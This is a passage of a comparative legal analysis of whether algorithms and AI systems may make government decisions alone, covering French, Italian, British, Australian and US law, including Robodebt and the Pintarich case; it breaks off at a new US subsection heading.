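A group of senators then asked the Constitutional Council, which can review a statute before it takes effect, to strike the provision down. The Council's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) records their argument that an authority that decides by algorithm alone gives up its power to assess individual situations. They added that if the algorithm is self-learning, the authority does not even know which rules it has applied. Because such an algorithm makes its own rules, they argued, the state has handed it the rule-making power that Article 21 of the Constitution gives to the prime minister.

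The Council replied that the law lets an algorithm assess a case only under rules and criteria that the controller (the body that decides why and how to process the data, here normally the authority itself) has defined in advance. It added that the law did not permit decisions without a legal basis, so nobody had given up any rule-making power. This is a good answer for fixed-rule software, but for self-learning systems it assumes what the senators disputed, that somebody defined the rules beforehand. The Council had to deal with those systems separately.

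### Notice, appeal and sensitive data

If a computer program refuses a student in Lille a grant because her parents earn too much, the refusal has to meet several conditions under the Council's ruling.

The letter must state that an algorithm produced the decision, and the authority must tell her the algorithm's main features if she asks. The Council concluded from this duty that an authority may not base any individual decision solely on an algorithm if disclosing how it works would harm an interest the law protects, such as defence secrecy or the detection of offences. A grants agency that kept its fraud rules secret could therefore use them to choose whom to investigate, but could not refuse the student a grant on the basis of those rules alone.

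She must also be able to appeal within the administration, and whoever decides that appeal may not rely exclusively on the algorithm. This appeal is the only point before a court case at which French law guarantees her a human decision-maker. It would help her if the program had used an out-of-date tax return, but much less if the income figure was right, because the official has to apply the same ceiling as the program. If she goes to court, the judge can require the authority to disclose the algorithm's characteristics.

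Finally, the algorithm may not process sensitive data, which means data on racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetics, biometrics, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. France could not fully automate a disability allowance that depended on health data, even if a doctor had already certified the degree of disability and only arithmetic remained. The condition guards against discrimination and has little to do with how hard a decision is. It is easy to circumvent by accident, since a postcode is not sensitive data but may reveal a good deal about ethnic origin.

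### Mastery of the system

The most important condition for AI is that the controller must have mastery (*maîtrise*) of the system and of any changes to it, so that the controller can explain to the student, in detail and in a form she can understand, how the system handled her case. The Council concluded from this duty that an algorithm can never be the sole basis of an individual administrative decision if it can revise the rules it applies without the controller's control and validation.

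If the system that decides the grant adjusts its own criteria every night, the authority may know what rule it applied in September but not what rule it applied on the day it refused this student. It then cannot give her the explanation she is entitled to.

The ruling still permits some uses of machine learning in French administration. A system may propose a new rule if the authority examines and approves the rule before it takes effect. The ruling does not apply where a system only advises an official, because the decision is then not based solely on the system's result.

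### A model that is trained and then frozen

Developers train many machine-learning models on past cases and then freeze them, so that their internal settings stay the same until someone installs a new version. Such a model cannot revise its own rules, so it would pass a literal reading of the French test.

Freezing a model does not seem enough to make its use lawful, because the Council derived its ban on self-revising algorithms from the duty to explain, which a frozen model can still fail. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house, described that duty in almost the same words the Council later used. According to its explanatory note, the amendment aimed to prevent decisions by algorithms that the administration no longer controls and cannot explain, such as deep learning. The note does not bind a court, but it suggests that the drafters worried about opacity at least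 as much as about self-revision.

On this reading, the agency must freeze its model, but whether that is enough depends on the kind of model. Suppose the grants agency fits a formula with six weights to past cases and then fixes the weights. It can tell the student how many points she got for each item and where the threshold lies. If it used a large neural network instead, it could print out millions of numbers without explaining her result. Validation in Coglianese's sense, which shows that a system is accurate across a sample of cases, would not satisfy the French rule either, because the student is entitled to know how the system treated her.

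The requirement that the controller define the rules in advance is a further obstacle. An agency has arguably defined its rules if it tests, understands and adopts a trained formula, but it has not done so if it buys a model and checks only the error rate.

These difficulties are greater with language models. If an agency uses a model hosted by a company, the company may replace it with a newer version, which would change the rules without the agency's validation. An agent that keeps notes on earlier cases may use them to treat October's applicants differently from September's, even though its underlying model has not changed. A language model can also produce a fluent explanation for each applicant, but the explanation may not describe what led to the result, so an authority that relied on it would need an independent way to check it.

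### University admissions

The Constitutional Council's 2020 ruling concerned algorithms that help humans rather than replace them. Applicants to French universities use a national platform, Parcoursup, but each institution assesses its own candidates, and some use software for an initial sorting. The education code largely exempted institutions from the usual duties to disclose such algorithms. Institutions only had to tell candidates that they could ask for the criteria and the reasons for their own result. The national students' union UNEF challenged this exemption, as the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) explains.

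The Council upheld it with one reservation, which is that after each year's admissions round every institution must publish the criteria it used and specify how far it used an algorithm to apply them. The Council accepted that parliament could protect the secrecy of the teaching staff's deliberations. It also relied on admissions not being fully automated. Institutions need not use an algorithm at all, and those that do may not base a decision exclusively on one. A committee and then the head of the institution must assess the merits of each application.

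Under the two French rulings, an authority must be able to explain in detail what an algorithm did if it decided alone, but can disclose less about it if a committee decided with its help, because the committee has a right to deliberate in private. The result is awkward, since a candidate whom the software ranked 4,000th, and whose file the committee barely opened, may learn less than a student whom a grants program refused outright. The ruling on committees makes sense if the committee really assesses each file. In a report available from Vie publique, France's Defender of Rights, an official ombudsman, has raised doubts about how substantial the human part of "partly automated" decisions is.

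### French courts

According to INC (2019), a French consumer institute, an ordinance of December 2018 rewrote the 1978 law, and the rules on automated decisions are now in Article 47. Under the article's first rule, no judicial decision that involves assessing a person's behaviour may be based on automated processing of personal data meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. The 1978 law has contained a version of this rule from the start.

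The administrative rule bars decisions based solely on automated processing unless they meet the conditions above. The rule for courts omits the word "solely", so a court's assessment of behaviour may not rest on a personality evaluation of this kind at all. A French judge therefore could not base a sentence even partly on a program's estimate that the defendant is impulsive and likely to reoffend, however carefully the judge weighed it against other evidence.

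The rule is strict, but it does not cover software that looks up precedents or calculates interest on a debt, because such software does not evaluate anyone's personality. Judges may use these tools, but they may not let them give judgment by themselves on the basis of personal data, because the exception that parliament created in 2018 covers only administrative decisions.

### Italy's teachers

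In 2015 Italy's parliament authorised an extraordinary plan to hire school teachers on permanent contracts. The statute required the education ministry to go through each teacher's preferred provinces in order, and the ministry used an algorithm to assign the posts. *Cons. Stato Sez. VI, Sent., (ud. 06/12/2018) 08-04-2019, n. 2270* (2019), a ruling by the Consiglio di Stato, Italy's highest administrative court, describes how some teachers who had asked for upper secondary schools received posts in lower secondary schools, in subjects they had never taught and in distant provinces. In the next phase, lower-ranked colleagues got the posts near home. The teachers complained that nobody knew how the algorithm worked and that no official had considered their individual situations.

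They won, but not because a machine had decided. The court held that the ministry should be encouraged to use software to make final decisions in standardised procedures with many applications, verifiable data and no discretion. It considered doing such work without human intervention a proper way to fulfil the constitutional duty of good administration, because software saves time and rules out negligence or bad faith by an official.

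The court's condition was that the algorithm remain an administrative rule made by humans. Officials may not leave discretion to the software, so they must exercise it when they design the program and provide a reasonable solution for every possible case. Citizens and judges must be able to understand the rule, including who wrote it, how they developed it, what priorities it contains and which data it uses. The ministry could not explain why the algorithm had not produced the results these teachers expected, and that alone made the procedure unlawful. The results also appeared to contradict the statute.

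### The principle of non-exclusivity

Eight months later, the same division of the Consiglio di Stato decided a similar dispute in *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019). This time the teachers were challenging a 2016 national transfer procedure that had moved them to provinces far from home, although the provinces they had chosen had vacancies. A regional court in Rome had ruled for them, holding that computers may only assist an administrative procedure and that the ministry had left everything to an unknown algorithm. The ministry appealed, arguing that the algorithm simply translated its instructions into mathematics.

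The Council of State dismissed the appeal but replaced the regional court's reasoning. It saw no reason in principle to confine algorithms to decisions without discretion, and it doubted whether the distinction still made much sense, because every exercise of authority involves some assessment. It added that technical discretion could also benefit from algorithms. Carloni's *I principi della legalità algoritmica* accordingly divides the Italian case law into an early phase, when courts treated discretion as a possible limit on algorithms, and a later one built on general principles.

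The court drew those principles from European data protection law. People must be able to know that an algorithm is deciding about them and to understand its logic. The algorithm must not discriminate, and it must not be the only basis for a decision that significantly affects someone. The process must therefore include a human contribution "capable of controlling, validating or refuting the automated decision" (Galetta and D'Ancona's translation in *Italy*). The court based this last principle on Article 22 of the GDPR but did not discuss the article's exceptions.

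Non-exclusivity seems to conflict with the court's praise for software that decides directly, which the December judgment repeats. If a human must validate each result, the software never decides directly. The two are compatible if "capable" means only that an official can examine and overturn any result, even if most go out unexamined. The court also referred to human action to set up or control the tool before, during or after its operation, which fits this reading. But it described its model as "human in the loop", in which the machine has to interact with a person to produce its result.

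The looser reading is probably better, since the stricter one would make much of the judgment pointless. In any case, the ministry lost because it had asserted that its algorithm followed the law but had not shown how, so the remarks on non-exclusivity did not decide the dispute.

The court insisted more firmly that the decision be attributed to the body that the law empowers to make it, and that this body be able to verify that the result is logical and lawful. Italian procedure also requires a named person to be responsible for each case. The judges remarked that this person evidently cannot be a machine unless the law expressly allows it, so the legislature has more freedom than it would under a constitutional rule.

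Parliament has since put non-exclusivity into legislation. The 2023 Public Contracts Code encourages authorities to automate the award of public contracts and permits them to use AI, but Article 30 repeats the court's wording about a human contribution. Galetta and D'Ancona suggest that the principle can also be read as requiring each authority to have someone in charge of the algorithm who can explain it to bidders, because an official who can explain a result can also reasonably confirm or reject it. An Italian counterpart of Albania's Diella could therefore evaluate tenders, but a human would have to be able to refute its evaluation.

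### Law 132 of 2025

Italy's general law on artificial intelligence, published in September 2025 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), goes further than the case law. Under Article 14, public authorities may use AI only to support their decision-making. A human must keep the power to decide independently and is solely responsible for the decision and the procedure. People affected must be able to learn how the AI works and trace how the authority used it.

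The wording of Article 14 seems stricter than the principle of non-exclusivity that Galetta and D'Ancona take it to codify. Under the 2019 judgment, it may be enough that a human could step in, whereas Article 14 presupposes a person who has the power to decide and uses it with AI's support. A system that issues refusals overnight, subject to correction if someone complains, would be hard to describe as mere support.

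The stricter rule applies only to AI, however. The law uses the EU's definition of AI, which covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output. A fixed-rule program like those the court praised probably falls outside that definition and remains subject to the 2019 principles. In Italy, then, conventional software may decide routine cases under human control, while AI may only help officials decide.

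The person Article 14 makes solely responsible may also have limited control over the system, which a supplier may have built and a superior may have chosen. Authorities must adopt technical, organisational and training measures to ensure responsible use, but they must do so with their existing staff and money. Bovens's objection to punishing an official for what others contributed applies here with some force.

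Other provisions of the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025) limit the law's reach. Article 6 excludes the intelligence services, national defence by the armed forces, certain cybersecurity work and some policing for national security purposes. These bodies must still respect constitutional rights, but Article 14 does not bind them in this work, which includes some of the most coercive things a state does. Under Article 3, the law creates no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the EU's AI Act. An authority might rely on that clause to argue that Article 14 adds little, though a court that agreed would leave Article 14 with almost no effect.

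In court cases, Article 15 reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting measures. The justice ministry regulates the use of AI to organise court services, simplify judicial work and handle ancillary administration. Until the EU's AI Act is fully in force, ordinary courts also need the ministry's authorisation to test or use AI.

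The Italian rule for judges is much broader than the French one because it covers every kind of case and every stage of reasoning. But it reserves the decision to the judge without excluding any particular input. An Italian judge who read a personality score and then made up her own mind would still comply with Article 15, although other rules might forbid using the score. A French judge could not base any part of the decision on the score, so only the French rule protects the defendant if the judge is inclined to trust the score too much.

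### Three tests on the same cases

The test in German administrative law is whether the decision involves discretion, in French law whether the authority has mastered the system, and in Italian law whether a human can check and reverse the result. These tests often agree on simple cases but give different results on harder ones. The table applies to an authority that wants to issue decisions without an official considering each case.

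| What the authority wants to automate | Germany | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed income test for a grant, by fixed-rule software | Allowed if legislation permits it | Allowed with notice, a human appeal and no sensitive data | Allowed if people can understand the rule and an official can correct the result |
| A discretionary permit, by fixed-rule software | Not allowed under section 35a | Possible if the authority can define the criteria in advance | Possible in principle, under the same conditions as the income test |
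| A decision without discretion, by a frozen neural network | Section 35a is no obstacle if legislation permits it, but the chain of legitimacy may be | Probably not allowed unless the authority can explain each result | Not allowed under Law 132: AI may only support the person who decides |
| The same decision, by a system that keeps revising its own rules | As for the frozen network | Not allowed unless the authority controls and validates each revision | As for the frozen network |

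The German test depends on the power being exercised and hardly at all on the machine. Section 35a treats a transparent formula and an opaque network alike, and leaves the difference to constitutional doctrine. The French test involves close scrutiny of the machine, but it is less help to an applicant whose case deserves an exception that nobody thought of when they wrote the criteria. Of the three tests, the French one is the best suited to AI systems that change over time, because it requires someone to approve the changes.

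The tests also differ in how easily an outsider can apply them. Reading the statute is usually enough to apply the German test. To find out whether a French ministry has mastered its software, a court needs access to the system and probably an expert. The Italian test for ordinary software requires facts about people, such as whether the official had the time, information and standing to overrule the result.

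The effect of an official's signature also differs by country. In Germany and France, a signature generally takes an administrative decision outside the rules on full automation, so an authority that cannot meet those rules has a reason to add one. An Italian authority has less to gain from adding a signature, at least when it uses AI, because Article 14 applies whether or not someone signs. But Italian courts may not always apply the full set of principles to software that only advises. *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza*, by the lawyer Benelli (2025), quotes a 2025 Council of State ruling that distinguishes algorithmic decisions from mere support for decisions that remain strictly in human hands. The ruling places such support within the traditional view of computers as an aid.

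## In Westminster systems, is a computer's output a minister's decision?

In Britain and Australia, a computer's output counts as a minister's decision if a statute says so. Otherwise the law is uncertain. An Australian appeal court has held that a computer-generated letter was not a decision, because no official had thought about the question it appeared to settle. Both countries have Westminster systems, in which ministers sit in parliament and answer to it for their departments. Unlike France and Italy, neither has a general law on when software may decide for the state, so lawyers start from older judge-made rules about who may exercise a minister's powers.

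### Officials who act as the minister

If Parliament gives a power to a particular person, that person may not pass it to anyone else without authority. Sales explains that otherwise the person could pass on the responsibility too. Applied strictly, this rule would bring government to a halt, because statutes give ministers far more decisions than they could make themselves.

The English Court of Appeal dealt with the problem in 1943 in *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works*, a case about a factory that the government had requisitioned. An official had made the decision, and the company argued that the responsible minister had never considered it. The court held that Parliament expects officials to do this work, and that their decisions are legally the minister's own. The minister answers to Parliament for those decisions, and for giving an important matter to someone too junior.

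Casale (2021), in *Around the Black Box*, calls this arrangement devolution and distinguishes it from strict delegation, which transfers legal responsibility along with the decision. Under the Carltona principle, responsibility stays with the minister. A later court called the official the minister's "alter ego".

The principle has a practical basis, that ministers cannot do everything, and a constitutional one, that they answer for what their officials do. Software fits the practical basis fairly well. In *A New 'Machinery of Government'?* (Miller 2023), the New South Wales Ombudsman writes that the reasoning seems general enough to permit some uses of automated tools. But he stresses that the principle rests on necessity, so a department cannot rely on it merely because software would be more efficient. He also holds that only a legal person can hold a statutory function, which rules out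 delegating one to a machine.

The constitutional basis is harder to extend to software. Bateman (2019) argues in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality* that public law by default attributes statutory powers to a human being who bears political and social responsibility. Sales also applies his warning about delegating to machines to the Carltona principle, because legislators have very often not considered automation. The most defensible position is probably that the principle covers software that carries out a choice an official has already made, such as a formula for calculating interest, but not software that makes the choice.

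### Keeping an open mind

The rule against fettering applies even when the right person holds the power. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), a company wanted investment grants for its gas cylinders, which cost about £20 each. The ministry's policy was to refuse grants for items costing under £25. The House of Lords allowed the policy, provided the ministry remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

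In *Lavender* (1970), the housing minister had a policy of refusing planning permission if the agriculture minister objected. As Casale recounts, the judge held that the housing minister had fettered himself so completely that he had not made the decision Parliament had made him responsible for.

These cases illustrate different faults that an automated system can have. Suppose a minister may waive a visa fee for people in hardship, and a program waives it for everyone below a certain income. An applicant just above the limit writes that a fire has destroyed her home. If nobody will read her letter, the department has the problem the Lords warned of in *British Oxygen*. If an official reads it but always follows the program, the department has the problem in *Lavender*.

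Sales expects courts to find automation unsuitable for some discretionary powers, partly because automated systems apply rigid criteria uniformly. Courts might allow AI only as an aid, for example to flag cases that need a closer look. Miller concludes that current Australian authorities in practice rule out fully automating discretionary decisions. The German rule in section 35a is similar, but an English or Australian court must also determine whether anyone kept an open mind.

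Rigidity is becoming a weaker objection because a language model can read the applicant's letter and take the fire into account, perhaps more attentively than an official with 60 files to finish. That might satisfy *British Oxygen*, but it would not satisfy *Lavender* unless the model's judgement counted as the minister's, which is again the Carltona question.

Sales also gives a reason to favour automation. Courts increasingly accept that applying a policy consistently is good administration, and the Supreme Court has sometimes held that people are entitled to have their applications decided under the department's own policy. Software is good at applying policy consistently, provided that someone deals with the exceptions.

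### Using Carltona against an algorithm

Casale wants to use the Carltona principle to challenge machine learning, and her argument starts from its opacity. A tool that Durham police used to predict reoffending contained 4.2 million decision points. If a court cannot trace how such a system reached its result, it cannot easily find a mistake of fact or an irrelevant consideration.

Statutes fill only part of the gap. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, breaching equality, privacy and data protection law. But equality law covers only listed characteristics such as race and sex, so it would not help residents of a poor neighbourhood if a system was biased against them for living there.

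Casale therefore proposes that courts ask whether the official was allowed to hand over the decision in the first place, which they can answer without knowing how the system works. Since the department remains legally responsible, she treats the handover as devolution under Carltona and applies the limits that judges have placed on it:

- **Seriousness.** In 2020 the Supreme Court held that the Secretary of State should personally have decided whether to intern the Irish republican Gerry Adams, given the statute's wording and the gravity of internment. Casale infers that machines might take minor decisions but not, for example, score people's risk of reoffending.
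- **Seniority.** In a deportation case, the House of Lords accepted two immigration inspectors as suitably senior, partly because they had 22 and 24 years' experience. For software, the equivalent would be evidence of reliability, although a court might intervene only if no reasonable minister would have used the system.
- **Oversight.** In 2015 the Supreme Court held that prison staff could not act as the Secretary of State when extending solitary confinement beyond 72 hours. The rule was meant to protect prisoners by bringing in someone from outside the prison.

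A human official's approval would not always make the decision lawful. Casale cites cases in which a statutory duty depended on an earlier judgement, such as whether a child was "in need", that the authority also had to make itself. If software makes that judgement, an official's later approval may come too late to meet the requirement. She contrasts *Lavender* with a 2005 case in which the Audit Commission had acted lawfully in adopting another inspectorate's ratings of councils, because the weightings were transparent and objective. She argues that an official who adopts an opaque score is in the position of the housing minister in *Lavender*.

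The comparison with the Audit Commission is useful because it explains why a published points formula might be lawful where a neural network is not. The argument's use of Carltona is weaker. Carltona permits ministers to rely on others, so a court would have to accept that a program can stand in for a minister before it could apply Casale's limits. A claimant would do better to argue first that the principle does not cover machines at all, and to rely on those limits only if that argument fails.

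Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, has less confidence in the doctrine. He argues that judges developed the non-delegation principle for the government of the 1940s, ostensibly to keep discretion, and political accountability for it, with the proper decision-maker. The principle has since become permissive, he says, and now makes extensive delegation easy. He considers how the approach would have to change for algorithms and concludes that the doctrine faces serious challenges in accommodating them.

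The cases Casale cites support his account of the drift. Courts have let officials issue deportation orders, set minimum terms for life prisoners and approve a breathalyser on which criminal convictions would depend. The Adams ruling went the other way, but it concerned internment without trial, which is an extreme power. If the law accepts that a minister can answer for thousands of decisions she has never heard of, the doctrine does little to prevent a program's decisions from being treated as hers too. The remaining objection is that a person at least considered each decision the officials made.

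### Where judicial review fits badly

In judicial review, a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, usually without deciding whether its decision was right. Sales thinks many of the existing tools of judicial review suit automated decisions. Judges can ask whether officials considered how relevant the system's inputs were, how accurate it was in live use and what it left out. They can also require an authority to have made reasonable inquiries into the risk of bias before adopting a system.

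The procedure is less suited to automated decisions. Courts normally decide these cases on written evidence, without experts, cross-examination or an order to disclose documents. Claimants must act promptly and within three months, which may be too little time to discover how a secret system works. Sales suggests that judges extend the deadline in suitable cases, hear experts, and restrict who may see commercially sensitive code. He would also require authorities to be candid before a claim begins, because claimants otherwise cannot show that they have an arguable case.

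A larger difficulty is that judicial review deals mainly with individuals, while one coding error can affect thousands of people. The Administrative Court has no formal process for examining claims about the same algorithm together. The Supreme Court has refused to strike down government policies merely because they create an unacceptable risk of unfairness. Sales would have the authority explain the whole system when there are signs of a wider fault, because the authority holds the information.

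His approach to remedies is more cautious. A court might give an authority time to repair an expensive and generally effective system rather than make the authority scrap it. He would also be somewhat more willing to accept reasons that an authority supplies after the event, but would scrutinise them closely if the accountable official cannot explain the result. These are sensible concessions to busy departments, but accepting late reasons could encourage an authority to work out its reasons only when someone sues.

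### The letter that was not a decision

Sales also notes that courts will have to consider whether an automated output is legally a "decision". The leading case is the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) about A$1.16 million, of which about A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the ATO to waive all the interest. The request went to an officer named Celantano, who had legal authority to grant it but wrongly believed he could not waive more than A$75,000.

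Pintarich and Celantano spoke by telephone in early December. Celantano recorded in a note that Pintarich would pay the tax itself while the ATO considered the interest, but Pintarich may well have understood that one payment would end the matter.

On 8 December Celantano keyed some information into a template for bulk letters. The computer system produced a letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name and sent it, and Celantano did not read it. The letter said that the ATO agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and that this "payout figure" included interest. Celantano later testified that he had not expected the letter to include the passage about interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on the last day allowed.

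The ATO then refused to waive the rest of the interest, and in May 2016 it agreed to waive only part. Pintarich argued that this later decision was invalid because the ATO had already used up its power to decide by sending the letter.

All three appeal judges agreed that his reading of the letter was the natural one, but he lost by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter was an outward expression, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair and create uncertainty for people who receive official letters, but they thought such situations would be rare.

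Justice Kerr dissented, pointing out that an authorised officer had received the request, discussed it and deliberately had the letter sent. If Celantano had dictated a letter and signed it without noticing a typing error, nobody would deny that he had made a decision. A court's order also remains an order even if it fails to express what the judge intended. Kerr would have asked whether the officer was following the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take the result for a decision. He added that complex decisions made without human thought were becoming ordinary, and that the legal idea of a decision could not remain fixed.

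He also found it artificial that the ATO treated the letter's payment deadline as a decision but not its words about interest. He noted that the bank, which was not a party, might have lent money it would otherwise have refused to lend.

The judges raised the possibility that Pintarich had a claim in contract or estoppel, a doctrine that can hold someone to a statement on which another person has relied. But they refused to let him add these arguments on appeal, because the ATO might have brought different evidence if he had raised them at trial. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, reports that the High Court declined to hear a further appeal, which she considers a missed opportunity.

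So a taxpayer could not rely on an official letter, even though he understood it correctly and did what it asked, because the official who sent it had not read it. The dissent is more convincing, because the ATO chose the templates and could have checked the letter, while Pintarich could not have known what was in Celantano's mind. The majority's test also gives agencies a reason not to check automated letters, since they can disown a promise more easily if nobody looked at it.

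Despite its fame, the case is limited authority on AI, because nobody had designed the template to decide whether to waive interest, and the majority accepted that their test might not apply to every kind of issue. If courts extended the test to systems built to make decisions, a refusal that no human had considered might not be a decision either. The application would then remain unanswered, and the applicant might have nothing to appeal.

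### Statutes that supply the missing decision-maker

Legislators can avoid this problem by providing that a computer's output counts as a decision, as section 2 of Britain's *Social Security Act 1998* does. Lawyers call this a deeming provision because it requires everyone to treat something as true whether or not it is. Australian statutes usually also name the human whose decision the output becomes. Under section 6A of the *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999*, the head of the department may arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which count as the head's own. Section 495A of the *Migration Act 1958* does the same for the immigration minister.

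If a computer rejects a pensioner's claim under such a law, she can challenge the rejection in a case against a named respondent. The department cannot argue that there was no decision because nobody thought about her claim. A similar provision in tax law would probably not have helped Pintarich, because the ATO had not set up its template to decide requests to waive interest.

Such provisions are common in Australia. Huggins cites a 2017 count that found 29 of them, covering 11 federal agencies. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, a review by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), covers 23 agencies with statutory authority to automate decisions.

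The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal bills, now treats a provision of this kind as necessary whenever a system itself makes a decision under legislation. According to OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), the bill must also nominate, by position or title, a natural person with ultimate responsibility. Somewhat inconsistently, the note also allows the nominee to be a public body with its own legal personality. Departments must take advice from the Attorney-General's Department before seeking to automate anything that involves discretion or evaluation. Senate committees check whether a proposed system would apply fixed criteria to cases that deserve individual treatment.

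Under Carltona, a court attributes an official's decision to the minister, but a deeming provision can attribute a decision to a department head even when nobody has considered the case.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, showed that having a formal decision-maker may achieve little. The government used the scheme to recover supposed overpayments of social security. A program that used no AI took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits.

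Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other half. Her annual income was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The program would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits and calculate a debt she did not owe. People in her position had to disprove the debt, often by finding old payslips. Staff had previously looked into such discrepancies themselves.

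Officials had plenty of warning. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging alone could not establish a debt. Huggins reports that in 2017 a Senate committee found a "fundamental lack of procedural fairness" at every stage. Tribunal members cancelled individual debts that year, but the department kept applying the method to everyone else. By the time the government conceded in court in 2019 that the method was unlawful, it had raised more than A$1.7 billion in such debts against over 400,000 people. A royal commission confirmed in July 2023 that the scheme was unlawful.

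The deeming provision in the 1999 Act was in force throughout, so Australian law already had a person to whom it could attribute a computer's decisions. But nobody had both the duty and the will to ask whether a particular woman owed the money. One department had the legal advice, another ran the program, and the recipients had to find the mistakes. Averaging incomes by hand would have been just as unlawful, but a clerk who had to telephone an employer would probably have noticed that the work had stopped in June.

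Robodebt also supports Sales's concern about individual justice. A person who won at the tribunal no longer owed that debt, but the program that had produced it kept running.

### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

In Britain, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* changed people's data protection rights against automated decisions but did not settle whose decision a computer's output counts as in public law. Sales thinks Parliament is best placed to give guidance but may not find the time, which would leave the courts to develop the rules case by case.

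Australia has discussed a general law for longer but has not passed one. The royal commission called for the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services (Attorney-General's Department, *Use of automated decision-making by government*). The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025 and published a summary in August 2025 (*Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing the framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

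Meanwhile a dispute arose over home care for older people. Human assessors visit applicants and enter their findings into the Integrated Assessment Tool, an algorithm that classifies each person's needs and priority. From 1 November 2025 the assessors could no longer override its results. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a senator asked officials what purpose the assessors now served. Ageing Australia, an industry body, said it had over 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*.

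The Senate passed a bill to restore the override, although the governing Labor party voted against it. Egan's *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026) reports that the aged care minister then promised that the government would devise its own form of human oversight. In October the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027.

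The independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a more general bill on 7 September 2026. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it would make agencies disclose where they use automation, give people a right to quick review, and require human oversight and a power of override for high-risk decisions. The parliamentary tracker OPAX, in *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), lists it as still before parliament, with no votes recorded. Private members' bills seldom pass without government support.

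The government wants there always to be "a person and responsibility in the chain of decision making", as the industry minister Tim Ayres put it in The Nightly's *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules*. The home care system already had a person in the chain, an assessor who typed in the answers at the applicant's home but had no power to change the result. A framework that requires only a human presence would permit the same arrangement elsewhere, so the override in Chaney's bill is the more important safeguard.

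## Does United States constitutional law require a human decision-maker?

The US Constitution does not expressly require a human to make government decisions, and no court appears to have ruled on whether an AI system could make them alone. But four constitutional doctrines limit who may exercise public power and how. Together they come close to the weak form of the human-officeholder requirement, since they seem to let software do much of the work if a properly appointed official holds the power and can overrule the result. Britain and Australia have statutes that treat a computer's output as an official's decision, but a similar act of Congress would have to satisfy these doctrines.

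Suppose the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, uses an AI system to fine employers. The system reads an inspector's notes and photographs, finds that a roofing company broke the rules on safety harnesses, and fines the company $9,000 without any official considering the case.

### Who is an officer?

Under the Appointments Clause, the President nominates "Officers of the United States" and the Senate confirms them. Congress may instead let the President alone, a court or a department head appoint "inferior" officers, who work under a more senior officer.

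The test for who is an officer comes mainly from two Supreme Court cases. *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) concerned the Federal Election Commission, some of whose members were chosen by members of Congress. The Court held that any appointee who exercises "significant authority" under federal law is an officer. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), it held that the in-house judges of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, were officers because they had such authority and held continuing positions created by statute. The Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026), a guide for members of Congress, lists rulemaking, enforcement and presiding over contested hearings among the recognised forms of significant authority.

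A system that fines roofing companies enforces the law, so its authority looks significant. The Office of Legal Counsel's *The Test for Determining “Officer” Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025), a Justice Department opinion that guides federal agencies, describes the test as one for "individuals". *Buckley* refers to "all persons who can be said to hold an office", in a passage that the Office of Legal Counsel quoted in 2007. This wording suggests that software cannot be an officer, but it does not settle whether software may do an officer's work. The Clause might regulate only individuals, which would leave Congress free to give software any power. Or it might allow only validly appointed individuals to exercise significant authority, which would rule out the OSHA system.

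The stricter reading fits the Clause's purpose better. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has explained that Senate confirmation makes politicians publicly accountable for bad appointments and for rejecting good ones. Nobody would be accountable in that way for a system an agency bought. The 2007 opinion also argued that Congress could not avoid the Clause by hiring a contractor to supervise the Justice Department and claiming that the office of Attorney General no longer existed. Buying software to do an officer's job looks like much the same tactic.

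The Supreme Court has not decided whether the Appointments Clause applies to a human who uses an officer's powers without holding an office created by statute. The question arose in litigation over Elon Musk's role in the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting initiative. On one reading of *Lucia*, the Clause does not apply to such a person. A federal appeals court suggested in 2012 that this would be "anomalous", and Justice Clarence Thomas has argued that the President may not create offices at his pleasure. If the Court agreed with Thomas, letting an AI system exercise the same powers in its own right would be hard to defend.

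### Acting in an officer's name

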